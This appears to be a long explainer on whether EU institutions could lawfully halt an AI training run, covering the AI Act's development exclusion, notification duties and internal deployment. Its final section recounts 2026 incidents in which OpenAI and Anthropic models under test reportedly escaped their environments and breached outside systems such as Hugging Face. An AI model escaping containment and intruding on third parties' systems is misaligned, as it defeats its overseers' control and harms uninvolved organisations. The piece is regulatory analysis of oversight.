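# Who Could Lawfully Stop an AI Training Run in the European Union

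## What stopping a training run means, and who holds power in the EU

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model's parameters from data. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once a developer has them, it can copy them, use them or sell access to them. In the European Union (EU), the main law on such models is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates models chiefly from the moment a company brings them to market, which is after training. Anyone who wanted to halt a run in the EU would therefore have to find a power in a peripheral provision of the AI Act or in national security law, export licensing, data protection, copyright or a new EU law. Different authorities hold these powers, and a run can finish before some of them can act.

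### The stages of a training run

Developers usually build a large model in two stages. In pre-training, computers run an enormous body of text, code or images through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of data. This scale is possible because nobody has to label the data by hand. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, such as example answers and tasks with a reward for good results, so that it follows instructions, writes working software or declines dangerous requests. Developers test the model during and after both stages, including intermediate versions, to learn what it can do.

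Those intermediate versions are saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Developers save them often in case hardware fails, so they lose little work when a run is interrupted. They can resume from the last checkpoint in the same building or, after copying the file, on another continent. An order that turns off the computers but leaves the checkpoint with the developer therefore only pauses the run, and a lasting stop also requires some control over the file.

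A training run is only part of a developer's research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An order that names a single run does not stop such experiments or prevent the developer from learning from them.

### Three ways to stop a run

The simplest way to stop a training run is for an authority to order the developer to stop, and to back the order with fines or court action. The developer controls the checkpoints and knows what the model is for, so the order can cover everything that matters. But the authority must identify a legal duty that the developer is breaching or is about to breach, and the developer must have staff or assets within the authority's reach.

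An authority could turn instead to the data centre. Developers often train on computers that belong to someone else. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Cutting the power halts the computation at once, and the building cannot be moved abroad. The difficulty is that the owner may have broken no rule, and might have to break a contract with its customer to comply. The AI Act is of little help. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current text, in which "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers (those who use an AI system professionally), authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that merely rents out computers is none of these.

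The loss of a market works differently, because nobody orders the run to stop. If the EU can keep a finished model off its market, a developer who counted on European revenue has less reason to pay for the training. The effect depends on Europe's share of the developer's expected revenue, and a developer who never meant to sell there has none to lose. US restrictions can also weaken the threat. In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its most capable models, as AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) recounts. While a block like that lasts, a European sales ban on the same models costs the company almost nothing.

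### Who may act

The EU has no general authority to prevent harm on its territory. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, in *Title I Common Provisions*, limits the EU to the competences that the Member States have given it in the treaties, a rule called the principle of conferral. A competence is the legal authority to act in a field, and any competence not given to the EU stays with the Member States. Each EU law must also have a legal basis, which is the treaty article that authorizes the law and limits what it may do.

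The European Commission sorts these competences into groups. In some fields, such as the customs union, only the EU may legislate. In others, including the single market, energy and research, the EU and the Member States share the power. In a further group, the EU may support national action but may not pass laws of its own. The list does not mention AI or computing, so a measure against a training run must fall under another heading. Civil protection and industry seem to fit an emergency shutdown, but in both fields the EU can only support national action. The AI Act falls under the single market, which explains much of what the Act can and cannot do.

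Conferral leaves some room for implied powers, which the treaties do not spell out but which follow from the explicit powers or from the EU's objectives. The Court of Justice has recognised such powers on several occasions, as EUR-Lex's *Implied powers* explains. They would be a weak legal basis for an order against a private company whose model is not yet on any market.

Two further principles in Article 5 govern how the EU uses its competences. Under subsidiarity, the EU acts in fields it shares with the Member States only where they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Under proportionality, it goes no further than necessary. A developer challenging a complete halt in court would rely heavily on proportionality and ask why a condition, an inspection or a short delay would not have been enough.

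Article 13 of the treaty, in *Title III Provisions on the Institutions*, also limits each EU institution to the powers that the treaties give it. An institution can therefore lawfully order a training run to stop only if the Union has competence in the field and that institution has the power to give the order.

The European Commission is the EU's executive, with one commissioner from each of the 27 countries. It oversees the application of EU law and, with few exceptions, is the only body that may propose new EU legislation. The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then adopt the law together. The Council normally needs a qualified majority: 55 per cent of its members, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?* warns against confusing the various councils.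 The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, sets the EU's political direction but has no legislative function. It could call for a halt to a training run, but developers would not be legally bound to comply.

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has "sole authority" to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Office has no separate legal existence, since the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. It employs more than 125 people in six units, by the European Commission's count, and their work also includes promoting innovation. The Office is advised by a Board of Member State representatives and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to a model that may pose large-scale risks.

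Member States have a smaller role under the AI Act than outside it. Each must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the national market, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify them. The Act does not give Member States authority to police general-purpose models. But the police, security services, export licensing offices and most data protection authorities are national, and the Act expressly preserves Member States' competence over national security.

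Judges will probably make the final decision on an order to stop a training run, whoever gives it. The Court of Justice of the European Union hears cases brought by companies, governments and institutions, and a developer could challenge a Commission decision there directly. A developer challenging a national authority's decision would go to a national court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

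### The AI Act as a law about products

Article 1 of the AI Act lists improving the internal market as the Act's first purpose. The same sentence also lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act uses the method of product regulation, setting common conditions for what companies may sell or put to use.

The Act distinguishes AI models, which are components, from AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to companies' questions. For systems, the Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as border control, and requires transparency about chatbots and deepfakes. It imposes no obligations on most other systems.

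The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines use a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language. Developers and regulators measure training computation in FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities and classes it as a model with systemic risk, though the provider may try to rebut this.

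Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document the model and its training process, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, report serious incidents, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intrusion, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from development.

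Although these duties mention development, they fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. Another term, putting into service, covers first use by a customer or by the provider itself, but the Act defines it for systems and not for models. Article 2(8), the development exclusion, leaves research, testing and development before either of these events outside the Act.

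Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not initially fine anyone for ignoring them. It began enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In between, the EU amended the Act. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems as well as models where the same company provides both, and for those systems can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty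 payments, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The Omnibus did not change the development exclusion. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the head of the law, specifies that even the new ban on intimate images should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

The Omnibus, which the institutions treated as urgent, also gives an idea of how fast the EU legislates. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

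### The example run

To compare these powers, suppose that a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, at a constant rate, in a data centre in a Member State. The constant rate is a simplification, because real runs speed up, slow down and halt when hardware fails.

The run uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It passes the Commission's marker of 10^23 FLOP after 48 minutes and the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 3.3 days, and it ends at thirty times that threshold. If an order takes effect on day 60, the developer has already used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and holds a checkpoint trained with that compute. A law proposed on the first day of the run that took as long as the Omnibus would enter into force 150 days after the run ended.

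The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If each chip averages 40 per cent of that, the run needs close to 90,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw a little over 120 megawatts.

The run has four variants:

| Variant | Where the run takes place | What the model is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | A Member State | Sale on the EU market |
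| B | A Member State | The developer's own use inside the company |
| C | A Member State | A defence ministry, exclusively |
| D | The United States | Sale by a company that does business in the EU |

The EU legislature wrote the AI Act for cases like variant A, except that the training run comes before the sale. In variant B, the developer may never sell the model. It keeps the model for itself, a practice called internal deployment, and might use it to write software or do research on the next model. In variant C, the run is for defence, the area where Member States guard their powers most closely.

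The AI Act covers the company in variant D because it applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. This gives the Commission a contact within the EU, but it does not give any European authority access to an American data centre.

### How much frontier training takes place in the EU

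Public data suggest that very little frontier AI training takes place in the EU. Dror Poleg charted the estimated training computation of frontier models from Epoch AI's database, and as of August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The chart assigns each model to the countries associated with it, which may not be where the chips were located, so an American company's run in a European data centre might not be counted as European.

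Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, estimates that Europe has around 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 11 per cent for China. Europe's share of world economic output is about 25 per cent, according to the same source. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Europe's 5 per cent includes European countries outside the EU. It also includes all AI computing, much of which serves users or runs smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. The EU's share of frontier training could therefore be well below 5 per cent.

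Variant D is thus the usual case, and the three variants on European soil are exceptions for now. Lack of capacity does not explain this, because Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's AI data centres will reach 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and the example run would use about a twentieth of that. It also forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8 per cent by 2028, then fall to slightly below 5 per cent by 2031 as construction elsewhere outpaces Europe's.

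## Checking whether the AI Act applies before a model is on the market

The AI Act is the obvious law to try first against a training run because it regulates AI models directly, it covers companies outside the EU, and one authority, the Commission, enforces its rules on general-purpose models. But whether the Act applies to a training run depends on several provisions that are hard to reconcile. Most of them make the Act apply only when a model reaches the market, while a few seem to impose duties on a company that is still training.

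### Scope and definitions

Article 2(1) lists who the Act applies to. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, general-purpose models appear only in point (a), which covers providers that place them on the market in the EU. For AI systems, the Act also applies to companies that put a system into service, to deployers in the EU, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A model can come under the other entries only as part of a system.

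Under Article 3(9) and (10), placing a model on the market requires a first supply in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that keeps a partly trained model on its own servers has not supplied it to anyone, in the ordinary sense of the word. Putting into service, defined in Article 3(11), includes supply "for own use in the Union", but the definition covers only AI systems, not models.

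The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) is a further obstacle because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model can therefore fall outside the Act both because its developer is not yet a provider and because the model, however capable, is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model.

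Recital 97 contains a narrower version of this exception, which Matteo Pistillo quotes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. This version covers only models whose *sole* use before release is research, development and prototyping, so a model that employees already use for ordinary office work might not qualify.

### The two research exclusions

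Article 2(6) permanently excludes from the Act AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university could rely on this exclusion, but a company that trains a model for sale could not, because sale is a second purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its release or first use, whatever the purpose, size or danger of the work. Training a model is development in any ordinary sense of the word. Recital 25, as reproduced on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, confirms that the exclusion extends to "product-oriented" work, so it covers commercial developers as well as academics. A system that results from this work must comply with the Act once it reaches the market or enters service.

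Two further sentences in Article 2(8) limit the exclusion. One requires the excluded activities to comply with applicable EU law, so the exclusion does not exempt developers from data protection or copyright law.

The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives an official who wants to intervene early a small opening. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose and outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. Pre-training does not meet this definition. An experiment that sends an unreleased AI agent onto the open internet comes closer, and whether it qualifies also bears on the Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the Act covered such an experiment, the Commission would gain authority over the test but not over the computation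 that produced the model.

The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer may train and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The AI Office can now set up its own sandbox under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the developer and the authority must first agree on a plan, so no authority can force a developer into one.

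The Omnibus did not change the rest of these rules. According to the text in the Official Journal, it replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added one, none of them about research. In Article 3, it changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of smaller companies. Article 2(6), all three sentences of Article 2(8), and the definitions of placing on the market, putting into service and general-purpose AI model are therefore unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's list of amendments also contains no change to Articles 51 to 55, which set out the duties for general-purpose models, or to Articles 88 to 94, which set out the Commission's powers to enforce them. The Omnibus allowed real-world testing of more kinds of high-risk system, but not of models as such.

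### Duties that seem to begin during training

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to Recital 112, the second case is included because training takes considerable planning and companies reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

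The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this rule even before the large pre-training run begins. By then, providers should have estimated the total training computation, and they should notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If it does not, they should keep monitoring their computing use and notify the Commission as soon as they can foresee crossing the threshold. The notification should give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the method, and the provider should believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

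Under the guidelines, a provider must normally count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data toward the model's training compute, even if it later discards the data. It may leave out computation used for failed experiments and for testing the model.

The developer in the example plans to use thirty times the threshold, so no honest error could put its estimate below the threshold. If it makes the estimate on the day the run starts, the notification is due by day 14, when the run will have used 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14 per cent of the total. In practice, a developer that needs close to 90,000 chips will know long before the run starts that it will cross the threshold, so the notification would be due before the run begins.

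This would give the Commission a useful early warning, but the provider is not asking for permission and does not have to wait for a reply. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and can support this with forecasts of the model's performance. The Commission will not accept planned safety measures as grounds for an exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may itself designate the model as one with systemic risk and may fine the provider.

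Two other recitals point to duties during training. Under recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should continuously assess and mitigate those risks, with measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Under recital 115, they should also provide cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle, where appropriate.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. This is the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, not the smaller experimental runs that may come before it. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The provider should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. According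 to the guidelines, the duties for models with systemic risk begin as soon as a model meets the legal condition for that class, which happens on the fourth day of the example run.

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its own enforcement on them, and it may amend or withdraw them. At least one passage in the July 2025 version is already out of date, because the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. A lawyer should check for a later version before relying on any paragraph.

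### Whether these duties bind a developer in mid-run

Suppose the developer in variant A, which intends to sell its model in the EU, has sent no notification by day 60. Has it broken the law?

Whether the AI Act applies during training may depend on what the developer does later. On this view, the duties during training bind only a company that eventually places the model on the market, and the Commission can enforce them only from that point. The definition of a provider supports this, since a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. So does recital 97, under which the obligations for providers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market. Article 52(1) would still give a developer that plans to sell its model a reason to notify on time, because the Commission could fine it after the release.

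The developer would object that it was being fined for conduct that the Act excluded at the time. The Commission would also lose much of the benefit of an early warning, because it could not enforce the duty to warn in time for the warning to be early.

The duties may instead bind from the start of the run. Article 52(1) expressly covers cases where the model has not yet reached the threshold, and recital 112 deals with training still under way. The Commission's conduct in 2025 fits this reading. When the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, it expected companies training or planning to train a model with systemic risk to notify it within two weeks. It limited this to companies training "with a view to placing the model on the market", so in the Commission's view the duty depends on the developer's intent.

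That condition is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 2(8) contains no test of intention, and recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented development, and so to companies that intend to sell. Intention is also easy to deny and can change during a run. A developer could announce on day 10 that it no longer planned to release the model in Europe, then announce on day 110 that it had reconsidered.

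A court would probably side with a developer that challenged an order to stop training. The exclusion is in an article of the Act, while most of the support for the opposing view comes from recitals and non-binding guidelines. The Commission has a better case for requiring notification. It could argue that Article 52(1) is a specific rule that takes precedence over a general exclusion, or that notifying the Commission is not a "development activity". Neither argument does much to support an order to halt training, because Article 52(1) requires only notification, while a halt would directly restrict development.

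According to the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office "encourages close informal cooperation" with providers during training, but this cooperation depends on the developer's goodwill. It makes little difference if the developer already sells another model. The company is a provider of that older model, but the Act's definitions and the guidelines attach most duties to each model separately.

### Internal deployment

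The development exclusion ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, so a developer that uses its own model in-house might end the exclusion without selling anything. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's paper, calls the legal status of such use an open question.

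The argument that the Act covers in-house use is fairly strong for AI systems. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, and nothing in the Act exempts internal users as such. On Pistillo's reading, a company that gives its staff in the EU an in-house coding assistant has put a system into service. It may also be a deployer, since it uses the system professionally. The Act could even cover a system that stays outside the EU if its output is used in the EU, for instance if a foreign company runs the system abroad to do research and the company's EU staff use the results.

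Pistillo also considers a bolder argument, that in-house use amounts to placing on the market. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. If the AI Act took the same approach, a company could place a model on the market by making it available to its own employees. Pistillo concedes that this strains the words' natural meaning and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. A court would want to know why the legislature had used both terms.

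General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, because Article 2(1)(a) does not apply to a company that puts a model into service. (The drafting is untidy, since Articles 2(6) and 2(8) do use "put into service" for models.) Pistillo relies on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that nearly all useful in-house deployment would meet this test, because a model can do little on its own. To automate research, for example, it needs an interface, access to computers and code, and permission to act. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker models but leave out the most capable ones.

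Another sentence of recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, weakens this argument. It says the obligations for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this sentence limits the rule about integration.

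The legal effect of a recital is also doubtful. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment that a recital may help interpret a rule. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Pistillo disregards a broad passage on research models in recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer could use the same principle against recital 97 and argue that a model is not on any market if nobody outside the company can obtain it.

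The European Commission takes a middle position. Its guidelines repeat the rule about integration and turn the recital's limit into a test for when in-house use counts as placing a model on the market. It counts if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Germany would probably meet this test. A model that only helps researchers design its successor is a harder case. The more of that work the model does, the easier it is to call it essential to the company's products, but the guidelines set no threshold and call for case-by-case assessment.

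A developer that uses its model only for research might also invoke the permanent exclusion in Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research and development, although recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, and can include trials in full-scale production.

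Pistillo takes two criteria from this, the scale and the purpose of the research. By these criteria, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, as would training a model to find out how its internal computations work. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The comparison has limits, and Pistillo raises several of them. Some pure science is enormous in scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection regulation gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, and it does not refer to scale. Purpose does not always separate research from product development either, because a general discovery about training can end up in a company's next product. These limits matter little for the example run, because its developer means to use the model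 both to write software and to do research, and Article 2(6) requires a sole purpose.

These arguments concern the *use* of a model, and a training run normally comes before any use. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) covers the period before any kind of deployment, but leaves open whether it protects every stage of development (experiments and planning, then pre-training, then post-training) or only some. The word "any" in Article 2(8) supports covering all of them. Someone arguing for a narrower exclusion could use the Commission's idea of the lifecycle to say that it protects the early experiments but ends when the large pre-training run starts. To accept that argument, a court would have to hold that pre-training, the largest step in developing a model, does not count as development.

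### Further training of a released model

Article 2(8) excludes work on a model from the AI Act only until the model is on the market. The exclusion no longer applies if a provider keeps training a model it has already released. Whether a training run is excluded therefore depends largely on whether it produces a new model or continues an old one.

The European Commission treats all of a provider's work downstream of a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It does so because developers build models through overlapping steps that make it hard to say where one model ends, such as merging the parameters of several models or distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. A provider that released a model in March and gives it another round of reinforcement learning in June would still be developing the March model. The development exclusion would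 therefore not prevent an order to stop the June training, although the Commission would still need a power to issue it.

A fresh pre-training run starts a new lifecycle and a new period of exclusion from the AI Act, so developers have an incentive to describe further training as training a new model. The run's starting point offers a rough check. If the run continues from a released checkpoint, the Commission could call it further development, whereas a run that starts from scratch would normally produce a new model.

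The same reasoning could bring the later part of a first run under the Act. If the developer of the example run released its day-60 checkpoint in the EU as a preview and continued training, it would spend the remaining 40 days and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training a model already on the market, because the guidelines do not treat different stages of development as different models. If Pistillo is right about integration, putting that checkpoint into an in-house coding assistant for EU staff could have the same effect. This is probably the best argument under the Act for authority over a run in progress, but a developer can avoid it by keeping its checkpoints out of use until training ends.

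The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the example run uses in a little over a day. A company that stays below the threshold would not normally become a provider of the modified model, even after releasing it.

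### Variants A, B and D

In variant A, where the developer trains in a Member State for the EU market, the Commission should have a notification by day 14. If none has arrived by day 60, the Commission can argue that the developer is already in breach, but it can fine the company much more confidently after the release. An order issued on day 60 to stop training would probably fail in court unless the developer had already released a checkpoint or put one to use in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

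The Commission's position is weaker in variant B, where the developer keeps the model for itself. The developer can argue that it is not training with a view to placing anything on the market, so even the Commission's own test does not clearly require a notification. That changes if the planned use would itself count as placing the model on the market. Using the model to write software that the company sells might qualify, while using it for research on the next model might not. In either case, the developer can finish the run before the first use. A developer that never intends to release its most capable model could therefore complete the run without having to notify the Commission.

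Variant D, the American run for a company that does business in the EU, follows the same rules as variant A, except that the company can also exclude the EU market. According to the guidelines, a developer that does so clearly and unequivocally is not the provider, even if another company later builds the model into a system and sells that system in Europe. The other company then becomes the provider. An American developer could exclude the EU market in the middle of a run, which would remove the basis for any duty that depends on its plan to sell there. If its engineers in a European office used the model in-house, the company might still be a deployer in the EU, and the Act would then cover their use of the system but not the training run in the United States.

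## How the Commission treated the boundary in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and almost immediately had to decide whether they covered events before a model's release. Its answer also matters for training runs, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and development from the AI Act on the same terms.

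### From the first requests to possible proceedings

OpenAI reported one of the incidents, a breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers made the May incident public in September.

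The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines these by their results, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment. Many computer intrusions cause none of these results. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's report does not settle whether the Act covers testing, since a company may report out of caution.

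Press reports give two dates for the Commission's formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not name the developers, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

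In the same week, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the requests to the incidents. The "dozens" of companies in its headline are probably the ones asked about copyright.

On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One of their topics was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These match those of the August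 requests, so both speeches probably describe that round.

Also on 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the Euronews report at length, adds that the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

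The Commission therefore most likely sent a general round of questions in late August and a second round, to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, by mid-October. It may instead have sent only one round, and the press learned in October who had received it. The difference matters legally because the Commission could justify most of the August questions by pointing to models already on the market, whereas questions about the breaches concern what a company did during testing.

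According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, then, there was an inquiry but no formal proceeding. The Commission already had a procedure for opening one, since the rules had been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

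### Duties during testing, but no enforcement

Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that in September the Commission repeated the position in its guidelines that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, begins with the large pre-training run. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that month that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. That statement makes it hard for the Commission to argue that it needs a new law, and a broad reading of the current one is in its interest.

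Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official who was more cautious in October. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official told Euronews. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

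The September and October statements are compatible if a developer has duties throughout testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something goes wrong outside. That would be an enforcement policy the Commission could change, not a limit on its powers. A developer could not safely rely on it, since an anonymous remark to a journalist does not bind the Commission.

The official's theory has some support in the Act. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market, which is close to the official's test. But that definition describes the risks a provider must manage, while Article 2(1)(a) determines when the Act applies to a model.

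The Commission could also argue that Article 2(8) excludes only research, testing and development activities, and that breaking into a stranger's servers is none of these. A court might accept this and hold that the exclusion covers the test but not the intrusion. Even then, the Commission would still have to show that the company was a provider and that its model was legally a general-purpose AI model, and both definitions depend on the market. The virus comparison has the same weakness, because it gives a reason to hold somebody responsible for an escape but doesn't show that the AI Act does so.

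The Commission's best textual argument probably comes from the exception for testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 3(57), such testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the developer meets certain conditions. The Commission could infer that a real-world test that breaks those conditions may count as one or the other. An agent, which combines a model with tools and permission to act, should qualify as a system. But a developer that meant to keep its agent in a closed environment was not running the kind of test that the definition describes.

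### The objection that nobody supplied the agent

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejects the Commission's approach. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having entered service. He thinks the legislature never foresaw this kind of problem.

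The definitions mostly support Scannell. Both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" require supplying the system, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. "Putting into service" must also be for the system's intended purpose, and an escape does not serve that purpose.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, draws a comparison with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori told Soares that AI raises the further question of whether a company need only say it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. A court could take the second approach and treat a badly secured test as close to a release. That would stretch the word "supply", and the Commission would be asking for it in a case that could end in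 a large fine, where judges tend to want clear rules.

Scannell's "very clearly" still goes too far. Articles 52 and 55 seem to impose some duties during training, and Article 2(8) makes an exception for real-world testing. A lawyer for the Commission would say that these provisions make little sense if everything before release falls outside the Act. Gori is more careful and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

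The objection also depends on the incidents having taken place before the models were on the EU market, as Euronews described them. The Commission may be checking this. If a company had already released one of the models in the EU, the exclusion would have ended for that model and the Commission would not need a theory about escapes.

### A failure of risk assessment

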